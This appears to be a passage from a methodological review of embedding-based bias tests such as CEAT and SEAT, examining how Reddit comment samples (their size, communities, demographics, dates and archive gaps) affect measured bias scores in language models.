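Only word-level SEAT shows an increase, and a simpler explanation for it is that Reddit supplied far more sentences. Husse and Spitz used 1,000 comments per word, while SEAT's original templates give eight sentences per name. SEAT's permutation test shuffles sentences, so extra ones lower the score needed for significance. With n sentences in each group, a score becomes significant at the 0.01 level at roughly this value:

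d ≈ 2.33 × √(2 ÷ n)

C6 has eight names per group, so eight templates give 64 sentences per group, and d has to reach about 0.41 to be significant. With 1,000 Reddit comments per name, about 0.04 is enough. For the occupation test, which has 26 names per group, switching from templates to comments lowers the threshold from about 0.23 to 0.02. This matches the results on that test, where GPT-2's score of 0.15 with templates wasn't significant, but with Reddit comments its score of 0.08 and BLOOM's score of 0.03 were.

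In word-level SEAT, eight results became significant with Reddit comments and one, BLOOM's on C3, stopped being significant. The eight are:

| Test | Model | Templates (not significant) | Reddit (significant) |
|---|---|---|---|
| C1 flowers / insects | BLOOM | 0.16 | 0.25 |
| C3 racial groups' names | OPT | −0.21 | 0.45 |
| C9 mental / physical disease | BLOOM | 0.31 | 0.10 |
| Disability | BERT | 0.08 | 0.63 |
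| Occupations | GPT-2 | 0.15 | 0.08 |
| Occupations | BLOOM | −0.09 | 0.03 |
| I1 African American women / European American men | GPT-2 | −0.52 | 0.67 |
| I2 the same names, fewer traits | GPT-2 | −0.88 | 0.20 |

Two of these scores became significant even though they got smaller, which only the larger number of sentences can explain. Another four were negative with templates. SEAT's test is one-sided, so a negative score never counts as significant, however large it is. GPT-2's −0.88 on I2 is a strong association in the unexpected direction, so the change to 0.20 is hardly evidence that a subtle bias was discovered.

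The remaining two positive scores grew, but only BERT's on the disability test changed by much. There, the comments seem to add something that templates lack. People who write "a person with a disability" probably write differently from people who write "a cripple", and those differences affect the vectors. The higher score may therefore partly measure the commenters' attitudes, which BERT picks up from the input sentence.

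CEAT's counts don't help decide between the two explanations, because its 10,000 draws make almost every score significant with either type of sentence. Testing whether Reddit makes subtle biases easier to detect would require using the same number of templates and comments per word, or a test that shuffles whole words instead of sentences. Husse and Spitz call their results on templates and Reddit inconclusive and say the better choice depends on the type of bias.

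### Four kinds of context in newer models

In *Profiling Bias in LLMs*, Schuster, Dinisor and colleagues (2024) compared more kinds of context and included newer models. They tested twelve, from BERT and GPT-2 to versions of Meta's Llama 3. Instead of WEAT, they used the stereotype content model, a theory from social psychology that people judge groups mainly by warmth and competence.

To build a warmth scale for a model, they took words that psychologists had classified as high or low in warmth, such as *friendliness* and *unfriendly*. They placed each word in up to five sentences and averaged its vectors, then averaged the results separately for the high and low words. The difference between these two averages gives a direction in the model's vector space that runs from cold to warm. Projecting another word's vector onto this direction gives the word's position on the scale. They built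 a competence scale in the same way, along with seven narrower ones, such as morality and status.

They checked the scales on words that they hadn't used to build them. If the classification lists a word as high in warmth, its position should be above zero. The researchers repeated this check with four kinds of context:

- sentences written by Llama-3-8B-Instruct
- example phrases from dictionaries, such as "friendly advice"
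- Reddit comments from May 2015, cut at both ends
- no context at all, only the word

With the model-written sentences, Llama-3-8B placed 79% of the words correctly for warmth and 81% for competence. BERT placed 79% and 83% correctly, and GPT-2 66% and 67%.

Schuster and colleagues compared the four kinds of context in four of the models, layer by layer. Reddit comments made GPT-2 much less accurate. BERT did much worse without context, which supports the view that bare words are poor input for it. The accuracy of Gemma-2B, a small Google model, varied widely across contexts and layers, while Llama-3-8B's was quite stable.

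Llama's stability doesn't show that newer models are less affected by the choice of sentences, since Gemma-2B is also from 2024 and was affected. The cutoff at zero may also exaggerate some differences. GPT-2 and the Gemma models gained up to ten percentage points in accuracy when the researchers used the average position as the cutoff instead. Context that moves all the words in the same direction would reduce accuracy at a cutoff of zero even if the model still separated warm words from cold ones.

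Ambiguous words also put Reddit at a disadvantage. The classification lists *acid* as low in sociability, but a search for it on Reddit will also return comments about chemistry and drugs. For the words that define the scales, the researchers gave Llama a dictionary definition so it would use the intended sense. With only five comments per word, one or two in the wrong sense can noticeably shift the average. CEAT uses thousands of comments, so a few in the wrong sense affect it less, but a larger sample won't help if most comments use another sense.

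### The case for sentences written by a model

Schuster and colleagues prefer model-written sentences for measuring gender bias. They told Llama to avoid names and gendered pronouns, so that a sentence about *friendliness* wouldn't also mention a woman. A Reddit comment may well mention one, which could add an association with women to the vector for *friendliness*. Neutral sentences should show the bias already in the model more clearly. They are also easy to produce in large numbers, whereas dictionaries often had fewer than five examples for a word. For a model used in a specific field, though, Schuster and colleagues recommend text from that field.

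The researchers used these sentences to compare 100 female and 100 male names. All twelve models placed the female names higher on warmth, and ten placed the male names significantly higher on competence. With 100 names per group, these results depend less on a few unusual names than those of a test like C6, which uses eight per group. But only the words that define the scales had model-written contexts, while the names appeared in templates such as "This is [name]". The researchers compared the four kinds of context only for accuracy, so we can't tell from their results whether Reddit comments would have changed the gender differences.

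A sentence can suggest a gender without containing a name or pronoun. In *When and Why Do Linear Bias Probes Fail?*, Hai and Li (2026) tested this in six models, from GPT-2 and BERT to Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. They used linear probes, simple classifiers that predict from a model's vectors which group a sentence mentions. They trained the gender probe on sentences about men and women, then applied it to sentences that mentioned a profession but no gender, with words such as *person* in place of *man* or *woman*.

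They measured the probe's performance by the AUC, the probability that it ranks a random sentence from one category above a random sentence from the other. An AUC of 0.5 is chance, and 1 is perfect. The probe separated stereotypically male professions from stereotypically female ones with an AUC of 0.69 to 0.87. The test covered only 16 professions, but the effect appeared in all six models. Telling Llama to avoid names and pronouns therefore removes the most obvious source of gender information but not all of it. The situations Llama writes about may also fit its own stereotypes, and four of the twelve models that Schuster and colleagues tested are Llama models.

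### Natural paraphrases of templates

Hai and Li also tested more natural versions of their templates. They started with 340 counterfactual template pairs, sentences identical except for the group they mention, for each of gender, race, religion and age. An instruction-tuned model rewrote pairs as natural sentences, and the researchers kept a pair only if both versions still contained the word for the group. They ran the remaining 208 pairs through three of the six models.

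In addition to the AUC, they estimated the separation s between the two groups. This is the distance between the groups' average vectors, measured relative to the spread within each group. In their mathematical model, the two measures are related as follows, where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution:

highest possible AUC = Φ(s ÷ √2)

At a separation of 4, the AUC is already above 0.997, so further increases in s hardly affect it.

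| Model | Category | s, templates | s, paraphrases | AUC, paraphrases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | gender | 10.4 | 5.3 | 0.996 |
| GPT-2 small | race | 15.4 | 8.5 | 0.996 |
| GPT-2 small | religion | 16.9 | 8.9 | 1.000 |
| GPT-2 small | age | 18.8 | 7.6 | 1.000 |
| GPT-2 large | gender | 16.4 | 9.3 | 0.996 |
| GPT-2 large | race | 24.3 | 13.9 | 0.993 |
| GPT-2 large | religion | 30.2 | 14.2 | 1.000 |
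| GPT-2 large | age | 33.3 | 13.4 | 1.000 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | gender | 8.3 | 2.8 | 0.984 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | race | 16.9 | 5.7 | 0.990 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | religion | 15.0 | 5.7 | 1.000 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | age | 18.5 | 4.5 | 0.999 |

The paraphrases reduced the separation, s, by 43% to 76%, most in Qwen, the newest and largest of the three models. Detection was still nearly perfect, so the AUC alone would not show how much larger the separation was with templates. Part of the drop may come from the smaller number of pairs, since s is hard to estimate from few sentences.

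The drop most likely occurs because varied sentences increase the spread within each group, which also lowers d on Reddit. But a probe that can tell *man* from *woman* shows that the model represents gender, which any competent model does, whereas WEAT measures whether the model links gender with something else, such as careers.

A model wrote the paraphrases from templates, so they keep the templates' subject matter, and the filter rejected most of the model's attempts. Reddit comments differ far more in topic, length and tone, so they might reduce the separation further, but the experiment doesn't measure that.

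Real text also contains many sentences that mention no group. When Hai and Li used their six models on sets in which only 30% of sentences mentioned a group and the rest had random labels, the AUC fell from 1.000 to between 0.67 and 0.73. CEAT avoids this problem by searching for comments that contain a test word. An auditor who sampled ordinary text without such a search would find a much weaker signal in the same model.

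### The Brown Corpus, Reuters and the European Parliament

In *Conceptor Debiasing of Word Representations Evaluated on WEAT*, Karve, Ungar and Sedoc (2019) ran WEAT with natural contexts before Reddit was used for this purpose. Their contexts came from the Brown Corpus, about a million words of American English published in 1961. They averaged each word's vectors over its occurrences in the corpus and ran three gender tests on ELMo and the larger BERT model, before and after applying a method for removing bias.

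| Test, before removing bias | ELMo | BERT |
|---|---|---|
| Career / family | 1.79 | 1.21 |
| Mathematics / arts | 0.94 | 0.23 |
| Science / arts | 1.32 | −0.91 |

BERT's 0.23 may be missing a minus sign, because its p-value of 0.78 would fit a negative score better. Most of these scores are larger than those from CEAT on Reddit, which gave ELMo about 1.3 and BERT 0.92 or 0.41 for career and family. Averaging a word's vectors removes much of the variation between sentences, which reduces the spread and raises d, so the larger scores don't show that the prose of 1961 was more sexist than Reddit. After averaging, ELMo's score for career and family is almost the same as the 1.78 that Karve and colleagues found for GloVe, which has only one vector per word.

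The Brown Corpus is also small. A word that occurs ten times per million words has only about ten contexts in it, far too few for a full CEAT run without reusing the same contexts many times.

Husse and Spitz suggest two larger sources from other fields, the Reuters Corpus of news stories and the proceedings of the European Parliament. Neither would suit all the standard tests. Members of parliament rarely discuss wasps or orchids, and they usually refer to one another by title and surname, so sentences with first names such as Amy or Paul would probably be scarce. A tester could use words like *woman* and *man* instead, but replacing the names can change the score considerably, as it did for ELMo on C6.

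## What Reddit's users, communities and style add to the score

A name's contextual embedding depends on the words around it, and Reddit users mention people in different settings than journalists or members of parliament do. If commenters mention men's names mostly when discussing work and women's names mostly when discussing home life, the vectors for the two groups will differ even in a model that treats every name alike.

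An invented example for C6 illustrates the size of this effect. Suppose a model gives any name an association score of 0.08 in a comment about work and −0.04 in a comment about home life, where a positive score means closer to the career words. Suppose also that 60% of the comments with male names concern work and 40% concern home life, while the proportions for female names are the other way round. The averages are then:

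male names: 0.6 × 0.08 + 0.4 × (−0.04) = 0.032

female names: 0.4 × 0.08 + 0.6 × (−0.04) = 0.008

The gap is 0.024 and the spread of the scores is about 0.06, so d is about 0.4, close to the lower of BERT's two CEAT scores on C6. A moderate imbalance in the comments would be enough to produce a score of that size, though BERT's score may well have another cause.

The attribute words absorb their surroundings too. If *salary* often appears in comments about men, its vector may move toward those of men's names.

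### Two readings of a CEAT score

A rough formula separates the sources of the gap between two groups:

gap ≈ m + k × c

Here m is the gap the model would show if both groups appeared in identical contexts, c is the difference between the contexts in which people mention each group, and k is how strongly context affects the model's vectors. In the example above, m is zero and the whole gap comes from k × c.

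A CEAT score can be read as measuring a model's bias over ordinary use, in which case both m and c count. This reading suits someone who plans to run the model on similar text. If a company used BERT's vectors to sort Reddit comments, a gap between men's and women's names could affect the results whether it came from m or from c. But the score then describes the model together with a kind of text, so the company couldn't use it to work out how the model would treat John and Amy in the same sentence, or in job applications, where c would be different.

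On the other reading, the score mixes the model's bias with the corpus's, and a tester can't attribute it to either without more evidence. Using the same comments for every model, as Guo and Caliskan did in one of their runs, keeps c constant but not k, so the comments can add more to one model's gap than to another's. A debiasing method could also lower the score by changing k without changing m. To remove c, a tester needs comments that differ only in the group they mention.

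Guo and Caliskan describe the combined effect size as the magnitude of overall bias in a model, but they explain negative scores by the contexts in which people use the words. If contexts can push a score below zero, they can also push one above it, so a positive score does not necessarily show bias in the model.

### Who writes the comments

Husse and Spitz describe Reddit's audience as mostly young, male and based in the United States, but they cite only a 2021 web article. Surveys from around 2014, the year CEAT's comments were posted, support the claim that users were mostly young and male. According to the Benton Institute's *Six percent of online adults use reddit* (2013), a summary of a Pew Research Center survey, 15% of American male internet users aged 18 to 29 used the site, compared with 5% of women the same age and 8% of men aged 30 to 49. If equal numbers of young men and women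 were online, about three-quarters of Reddit's American users aged 18 to 29 were men.

A later Pew survey found similar demographics. About 70% of Reddit's American users were men, and 56% were between 18 and 29 (Fortune, 2016). Among users who got news on the site, 47% called themselves liberal, 39% moderate and 13% conservative, according to Pew Research Center's *Seven-in-Ten Reddit Users Get News on the Site*.

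The American majority is less certain. Reddit's co-founder Alexis Ohanian told Poynter (2016), a journalism institute, that the site had 230 million monthly visitors, of whom more than 110 million, or about half, were in the United States. These figures are for visitors, and Americans may have written more than half of the comments.

Reddit's users have become more mixed since then. Pew Research Center (2025) surveyed 5,022 American adults between February and June 2025, and 26% of them used Reddit, according to the website Creator Handbook. The trade magazine JCK reports that Pew found 29% of men and 23% of women used it. If the population had equal numbers of men and women, men would make up about 56% of users, down from about 70%. Only 15% of people with at most a high school education used the site. *Three Years of r/ChatGPT* (2026), a study of posts about the chatbot, still describes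 Reddit as skewed toward young, male, white and educated users.

Verasight's *Fewer than half of Americans use Reddit* estimated that 45% of American adults used Reddit in the summer of 2025, compared with Pew's estimate of 26%. Pew drew its sample from postal addresses and let people answer online, by mail or by phone. Verasight recruited part of its panel online, which may have brought in more people who use sites like Reddit.

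These surveys don't show who writes the comments. Barthel, Stocking and colleagues (2016), in Pew's report on Reddit and news, found that a minority of users commented heavily. Gaffney and Matias (2018), in *Caveat emptor, computational social science*, found that a random sample of 7,400 accounts had written an average of about 97 comments each over ten years, but that a small number of users produced much of the site's content. CEAT samples comments rather than people, so someone who has written 9,700 comments is a hundred times as likely to supply a given sentence as someone who has written 97.

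Comments are also concentrated in a few discussions. *The anatomy of Reddit* (Medvedev, Lambiotte and Delvenne, 2018), a survey of research on the site, reports that discussion sizes roughly follow a power law, with an exponent of about 1.7 in the early years and 1.9 later. When the exponent is below 2, the few largest discussions hold a large share of all comments. One long discussion of a trial or a television series could therefore supply many of the sentences for a name, and CEAT's standard error would be calculated as if those sentences were unrelated.

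A tester could limit the number of comments from each user or discussion. The user limit would be hard to apply to every comment, because about 25% of the archived comments come from accounts that no longer exist. Reddit replaces the names of these accounts with the same placeholder, so the tester can't tell which comments came from the same person.

### Communities that use the same words differently

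Reddit consists of communities called subreddits, each with its own topic and rules. *SWEAT* (Bianchi, Nicoli and colleagues, 2021) measured how differently pairs of subreddits use the same words. Its Reddit posts are from 2014, the same year as CEAT's comments.

Their Sliced Word Embedding Association Test (SWEAT) adapts WEAT to compare two bodies of text instead of two groups of words. They computed a separate set of static vectors for each community and aligned the sets so that they could compare them. They then scored a list of topic words W against positive words A and negative words B in each community:

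S = sum of s(w, A, B) over W in the first community − sum of s(w, A, B) over W in the second

The effect size is the difference between the two averages divided by the spread, as in WEAT. A positive value means the first community uses the topic words more positively.

The researchers chose two pairs of communities that they expected to disagree: AnarchoCapitalism and Frugal about capitalism, and Childfree and BabyBumps about having children. Each topic had 12 words.

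| Communities | Topic | Effect size | p |
|---|---|---|---|
| AnarchoCapitalism / Frugal | capitalism | 1.31 | 0.005 |
| AnarchoCapitalism / Frugal | parenting | −0.64 | 0.15 |
| Childfree / BabyBumps | capitalism | −0.69 | 0.12 |
| Childfree / BabyBumps | parenting | −1.29 | 0.008 |

Both expected differences were large and significant. The other two, with effect sizes of −0.64 and −0.69, weren't significant, but the tests used too few words to rule out real differences. Bianchi and colleagues picked these communities for their opposing views, so most pairs of communities probably differ less.

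The parenting list includes *family* and *children*, which are also attribute words in C6. A CEAT draw might take its vector for *children* from a comment in Childfree or from one in BabyBumps. The surrounding words affect the vector and may bring it closer to one group's names, even though C6 doesn't measure whether people like children.

The connotations of the words that define pleasantness also vary with context. *SemAxis* (An, Kwak and Ahn, 2018) gives the example of *kill*, which may be much more positive in a discussion of video games than in a news story. *Kill* is one of the unpleasant words in C1, so it may be a poor marker of unpleasantness if many of its sampled comments come from gaming communities.

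Some communities hold biases that standard word lists miss. Ferrer, van Nuenen and colleagues (2020), in *Discovering and Categorising Language Biases in Reddit*, looked for them without choosing the attribute words in advance. For each community, they computed word vectors and averaged those for words such as *he* and *son*, and those for words such as *she* and *daughter*. They ranked the rest of the vocabulary by this difference:

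bias(w) = cosine of w with the first average − cosine of w with the second average

They then grouped the most biased words by meaning. They applied the method to gender in TheRedPill and dating_advice, religion in atheism, and ethnicity in The_Donald. In TheRedPill, sexual relationships and power were two of the most common themes among the gender-biased words.

Ferrer and colleagues warn that a community's biases need not match those of wider society and may even contradict them. They cite the belief, found in the TheRedPill community, that women oppress men. Communities also use slang such as *fugly* (very ugly), which no IAT word list contains. CEAT can capture such words only when they happen to appear next to a test word.

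Differences between communities also carry over to models trained on their text. In *Exposing Bias in Online Communities through Large-Scale Language Models*, Wald and Pfahler (2023) trained a separate copy of GPT-Neo, an open model with 1.3 billion parameters, on each of six datasets. Four came from Reddit: WallStreetBets, several cryptocurrency communities, comments about COVID-19 from across the site, and NoNewNormal, which opposed pandemic measures. The other two came from a Christian and a Muslim forum. Each dataset had between 1.5 and 2.8 million examples.

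The researchers prompted the six models with different social groups and used automatic classifiers to rate the answers for sentiment and toxicity. They mainly compared groups within each model, because some communities are ruder than others about everything. The type and strength of bias differed between models. The ratings are rough, because toxicity classifiers tend to flag words like *gay* and African American English as toxic even when nothing offensive is meant. The experiment also concerns what a model learns from a community, while CEAT gives a community's sentences to a model that is already trained.

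Random sampling weights each community by the number of comments it supplies for a word. If a word's average association is a₁ in one community and a₂ in another, and these supply shares p₁ and p₂ of its comments, the overall average is:

a = p₁ × a₁ + p₂ × a₂

Suppose a word's average score is −0.10 in one community and 0.10 in another. The overall average is −0.05 if the first community supplies three-quarters of the comments, and 0.05 if the second does. The overall average changes because each community's share of the comments changes, even though the model and the way each community writes stay the same.

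Weighting communities by their number of comments is sensible for describing Reddit as a whole. It is harder to justify for describing English, since topics such as gaming and finance probably make up a different share of the language than of Reddit. Sampling equally from each community would give a tiny community as much influence as a huge one. Reporting separate scores for several large communities would at least show how much they differ.

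### What the archive lacks and what it repeats

Most research on Reddit depends on a collection that Jason Baumgartner published in July 2015 and said contained every publicly available comment. Husse and Spitz took their 2014 comments from his archive, and Guo and Caliskan's comments probably come from there too.

Reddit numbers its comments in sequence, so Gaffney and Matias could look for gaps in the numbering. They counted 943,755 possibly missing comments up to February 2016, or 0.043% of the total. Some of these numbers may never have belonged to a comment, and others belonged to private communities. Baumgartner looked up 666,542 of the numbers again and found that 101,257 belonged to real comments.

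The missing comments cluster in certain periods, including the months before a 2015 protest in which many communities closed temporarily. They are also spread unevenly across communities. A community's size and creation date together explained only 31% of the variation in how many of its comments were missing.

Such a small share of missing comments can hardly affect a CEAT score. If 0.043% of a word's comments were missing and their association scores lay five standard deviations from the rest, the average would be off by only about 0.002 standard deviations. The risk is greater for rare names, badly affected communities and data from after February 2016, when the losses grew. By June 2017, a total of 35.8 million comments were missing.

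Deleted comments are probably a bigger problem. The archive still has a record of them, so they don't count as missing, but their text is gone. Medvedev and colleagues note that current records distinguish comments deleted by users from those removed by moderators, but that it is unclear whether the early records do. Moderators presumably remove insults and slurs more often than other comments, so the sample may contain less open hostility than users posted. This would tend to lower scores for race and gender, but the size of the effect depends on how quickly the archive copied comments after they were posted.

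The archive also contains repeated text, because automated accounts post the same sentence many times and users often quote the comment they are replying to. If a repeated sentence contains a test word, each copy can enter the sample as a separate context. *Three Years of r/ChatGPT* excluded deleted or removed posts, posts by moderators, and posts with fewer than ten words or fewer than two comments. Guo and Caliskan mention no comparable filter in the description of their corpus.

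CEAT keeps only four words on either side of the test word, which can also cut off the context that marks a quotation or sarcasm. In the comment "My uncle says every wasp is evil, which is nonsense", with *wasp* as the test word, the model receives everything except *nonsense*. The input therefore includes the uncle's opinion but not the writer's rejection of it. People often use sarcasm in reply to an earlier comment, which the model never receives.

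Searches for names also pick up unwanted comments. Like *Bill* in C6, the names Jack, Frank, Heather, Ebony and Jasmine in C3 are also ordinary words. Matching capital letters removes many of the wrong uses, but not those at the start of a sentence, and it doesn't exclude comments about celebrities. A search for Lamar will also find comments about the rapper Kendrick Lamar, and one for Deion will find comments about the American football player Deion Sanders. The rarer the name, the more one famous person can dominate its comments, and the score may then reflect associations with rap or football more than with African Americans.

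### Slang, sarcasm and grammatical errors

Two studies from 2026 changed the style of test sentences while keeping their content the same. Both examined newer models' answers rather than their embeddings.

For *Social Bias in Chinese Large Language Models under Social Media Expressions*, Zhou (2026) wrote 73 stereotypes in Chinese about gender, region and occupation. Each had a formal version, a formal version about a different group, and a social-media version that used slang, emoji, sarcasm or references to online events. Zhou asked six models what proportion of people in society hold each view, on a scale from 1 (almost nobody) to 5 (almost everyone). An earlier pilot study asked how plausible the statements were, but 80% of the ratings were 1 or 2, which left little room for differences.

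The group difference in the table is the rating for the formal stereotype minus the rating for the same sentence about the other group. The other two columns give the change from the formal to the social-media version, one for 36 items without sarcasm and the other for 36 items with it.

| Model | Change with slang, emoji or events | Change with sarcasm | Group difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.7-Max | −0.69 | −1.56 | 2.08 |
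| DS-v4-Flash | −0.67 | −1.08 | 1.44 |
| GPT-5.5 | −0.31 | −0.83 | 1.53 |
| DS-v4-Pro | −0.61 | −0.83 | 1.26 |
| Kimi-K2.6 | −0.08 | −0.53 | 0.95 |
| MiMo-V2.5 | −0.50 | −0.25 | 0.84 |

All the changes were significant except Kimi's for slang and MiMo's for sarcasm. Zhou warns against treating the lower ratings as a sign of less bias. A sarcastic sentence uses apparent praise to insult, so a model may not reliably identify which view to rate. Slang and emoji may also make a model's answers more cautious.

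Zhou wrote social-media versions about only one of the two groups, so the experiment shows that style changes the ratings, but not whether it changes the gap between groups. If slang lowers the ratings for both groups by the same amount, the gap stays the same. The experiment also can't separate the effect of emoji from that of slang, because 72 of the 73 social-media versions contained emoji.

Marcuzzi, Christoph and colleagues (2026) measured the gap in *Investigating the Impact of Learner Errors on Social Bias* by inserting errors typical of people learning English into three existing tests and running the tests on five open-weight models. The errors involved articles and similar words, prepositions, verbs and spelling. The clearest results came from WinoBias, in which a model must decide which of two workers a pronoun refers to. The bias score is the model's accuracy when the right answer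 fits a gender stereotype minus its accuracy when the right answer contradicts one, in percentage points. Both sentences in a pair contained the same errors.

| Model | No errors | 10% of words | 20% | 30% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion parameters | 29.2 | 30.7 | 31.8 | 34.4 |
| Mistral 3.2, 24 billion | 16.0 | 18.5 | 20.4 | 22.2 |
| Qwen2.5, 7 billion | 20.0 | 21.4 | 23.1 | 22.9 |
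| Qwen2.5, 14 billion | 11.5 | 12.7 | 14.2 | 16.7 |
| Qwen2.5, 32 billion | 6.7 | 9.2 | 10.4 | 12.2 |

Learners typically make errors in 10% to 20% of words, so the last column is an extreme case. The increase comes from sentences that contradict the stereotype. In the largest Qwen model, an error rate of 30% reduced accuracy on these sentences from 90.0% to 78.7%, while accuracy on sentences that fit the stereotype fell only from 96.7% to 90.9%. The models seem to rely more on the stereotype when errors make a sentence harder to follow. Preposition errors had the largest effect, probably because a wrong preposition can change who does what.

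Further training supports this explanation. After Marcuzzi and colleagues trained the Llama model on text with errors, adding more errors raised its bias score less on WinoBias and no longer raised it on BBQ, a question-answering test. Without this training, the effect of errors was less regular on BBQ, and on a third test, which asks models to choose who receives a benefit, it was significant only at the highest error rate. The results were also weaker for race and religion than for gender.

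These tests have answers, while CEAT compares vectors, so neither study can be used to predict how much slang or bad grammar changes a CEAT score. Much of the effect may cancel if comments about both groups contain the same amount of slang and bad grammar, but it is less likely to cancel when different people write about the two groups. If one name appears mainly in joking comments from one community and another appears mainly in earnest comments from a different community, the comments differ in style as well as topic, and CEAT cannot separate the effects of those differences from the effect of the name.

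### The defence that every corpus has a population

Guo and Caliskan acknowledge that Reddit comments carry their writers' biases, but so would text from any other source. Journalists, Wikipedia editors and members of parliament are not a random sample of English speakers either, and they have their own habits when writing about men and women.

Bianchi and colleagues applied SWEAT to about 40,000 articles from two Italian newspapers, using 12 words connected with the politician Silvio Berlusconi. *Il Giornale*, which Berlusconi indirectly owned, used the words significantly more positively than the centre-left *La Repubblica*, with an effect size of −1.33. The sign is negative only because *La Repubblica* came first in the comparison. The difference is about as large as the one between Childfree and BabyBumps, so replacing Reddit with professionally edited text wouldn't remove the influence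 of the source.

Every corpus comes from a particular population, so Reddit isn't uniquely unsuitable. But a score from Reddit comments still doesn't measure a model's bias in English generally. Any claim about the score should therefore name the corpus, as in "BERT scored 0.41 on C6 with Reddit comments from 2014."

Running the same test on news articles would help show whether Reddit's users affect BERT's score. If the score differed greatly between Reddit and news, a single figure for BERT's bias would make little sense. Similar scores would make Reddit's young male users an unlikely cause, but the association between men and careers might still come from the text rather than the model, since journalists may also mention men's careers more often than women's.

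## When the comments were written, and whether the model was trained on them

The date of a Reddit sample determines which events, people and expressions its sentences mention. It also affects whether a model could have been trained on the same comments. BERT's training text contained no Reddit comments, so for BERT the date matters only because it affects what the comments mention. Some later models were trained on Reddit's archive, so CEAT may test them on comments that were in their training data.

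### The years in use

Guo and Caliskan sampled comments from all of 2014, as did Husse and Spitz, who list this narrow window among the limitations of their work. Schuster and colleagues used comments from a single month, May 2015.

*A Robust Bias Mitigation Procedure Based on the Stereotype Content Model* used the 2018 comments only for retraining and reused Guo and Caliskan's sample for the bias test. That sample dates from 2014, so anyone who runs the released version of CEAT in 2026 is testing a model on twelve-year-old sentences.

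The year the comments were written affects which people the names refer to. C6 includes Joan among its female names and Bill among its male names. The comedian Joan Rivers died in September 2014, and allegations of sexual assault against Bill Cosby became a major news story that autumn. A random sample of 2014 comments probably contains many about both. Comments about Rivers often discuss her career, which could weaken the association between women's names and family.

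The use of attribute words changes too. *Home* is one of the family words in C6, but after the pandemic began in 2020, many people wrote about working from home. That would bring the vector for *home* closer to those for *office* and *salary*, so the test would separate career from family less clearly. The effect on d is hard to predict, because d wouldn't change if every name's association score shrank by the same proportion.

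Updating the word lists doesn't solve this. *Karen* isn't in the standard lists, but a tester looking for common women's names might well add it. In 2014 it was mostly a name, but by 2020 it was also slang for an entitled white woman, so the contexts in the test would be very different depending on which year's comments were used.

A single news story can skew a one-month sample more than a one-year sample. Schuster and colleagues also used at most five comments per word, so one popular topic in May 2015 could account for most of a word's contexts.

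### Communities that Reddit later banned

Reddit banned fatpeoplehate, a community that mocked overweight people, in June 2015, and the racist community CoonTown two months later. In *You Can't Stay Here* (2017), Eshwar Chandrasekharan and colleagues found that more of the two communities' users left Reddit than expected, and that those who stayed used at least 80% less hate speech. Hate speech did not increase significantly in the communities these users moved to.

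The 2014 and May 2015 samples both predate the bans, so they may include comments from communities that no longer exist. The effect of such a community on a word's score depends on the share of the word's comments it supplied. Suppose a racist community supplied 0.5% of the comments with African American names, and the names' association scores were 0.20 lower there than elsewhere. The names' average score would fall by 0.001, too little to notice. If the names were so rare that the community supplied 10% of their comments, the average would fall by 0.02. With a standard deviation of 0.06, that would change d by about 0.33.

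Later samples have the same problem with other communities. In 2020, Reddit banned The_Donald, one of the four communities in Ferrer and colleagues' study. A tester who compares comments from 2018 and 2022 is therefore partly comparing Reddit before and after the ban.

### How bias in text changes over time

Researchers have measured long-term change in books and newspapers by computing separate static word vectors for each period. *Word Embeddings Quantify 100 Years of Gender and Ethnic Stereotypes* (2017) found that gender bias declined over the twentieth century but remained significant. The word *emotional*, however, became much more strongly associated with women. The researchers caution that such vectors are noisy, so they focus on large shifts rather than the ranking of single words.

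For *New York Times* articles, they pooled three years at a time, so their result for 2000 covers 1999 to 2001. Pooling gives each estimate more text and makes it less dependent on one year's news, but it also blurs sudden changes. A CEAT tester could pool comments in the same way by drawing equal numbers from several years.

*No Word Embedding Model Is Perfect* (2022) applied WEAT to news articles from liberal, neutral and conservative outlets, with separate word vectors for each year. Over 12 years, gender bias fell slightly, while ethnic and religious bias rose. If Reddit changed in a similar way, an old sample could overstate gender bias in current comments and understate ethnic and religious bias, so no single correction for the sample's age would work for all three.

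Reddit's archive is large enough to compare comments from different years. *Unsupervised Detection of Contextualized Embedding Bias with Application to Ideology* (2022) draws on a collection of comments posted in political communities between 2008 and 2019. The researchers used only those from 2013 to 2019, when the network of communities was large enough, and made a new list of 1,000 political concepts for each year. The study concerns ideology, so it offers little evidence about the associations in C3 or C6. But unlike the fixed WEAT lists, its yearly lists allow for changes in what people discuss.

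Results from vectors trained on each year's text probably exaggerate how much CEAT's results would change with the year of the comments. Those vectors come entirely from one period's text, whereas in CEAT a different year changes only the contexts (c in the earlier formula, gap ≈ m + k × c), not the model's own gap m.

A tester could measure the effect with fairly little computation by running one unchanged copy of BERT on comments from 2014, 2016, 2018 and so on. With 1,000 draws per year, the standard error is about 0.013 to 0.025, so a change of 0.1 in the combined effect size would be easy to detect. Because the model would be the same, such a change would have to come from the comments.

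### What the models learned from

Guo and Caliskan list the training data of their four models. ELMo was trained on the Billion Word Benchmark, which contains sentences from news articles. BERT was trained on English Wikipedia and BookCorpus, a collection of self-published books. GPT was trained only on BookCorpus, and GPT-2 was trained on WebText, about 40 gigabytes of text from web pages.

OpenAI built WebText, GPT-2's training data, from pages that Reddit users had linked to in posts with at least three points, a score based on other users' votes. GPT-2 was therefore not trained on Reddit comments, except where a linked page quoted one.

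By contrast, *OPT* (2022), the paper that introduced the OPT model, lists five sources of training data, including a set of Reddit comments from Pushshift, Jason Baumgartner's archive. Husse and Spitz took their test comments from the same archive.

| Model | Training text | Could it include comments from 2014? |
|---|---|---|
| ELMo | news sentences | no |
| BERT | books and Wikipedia | no |
| GPT | books | no |
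| GPT-2 | web pages linked from Reddit | only as quotations |
| OPT | books, news, web pages and Reddit comments, among others | yes |
| OLMo-1B | Dolma, an open corpus that includes Reddit text | yes, and a tester can check |

Schuster and colleagues tested twelve models, including OLMo-1B from the Allen Institute for AI and versions of Llama 3 and Gemma. The developers of Llama 3 and Gemma haven't published their training text, so a tester can't rule out that those models were trained on the comments from May 2015.

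This problem therefore doesn't affect the original CEAT scores, but the comments may have differed in style from the models' training text. Novels and encyclopedia articles contain little Reddit slang, so a model trained on them may produce less informative vectors for words in such comments, which could make its associations look weaker or more erratic. GPT-2 had the lowest average score of the four models, even though its training text had the closest connection to Reddit. This is weak evidence about the effect of familiarity, because GPT-2's crowded vectors also distort its scores.

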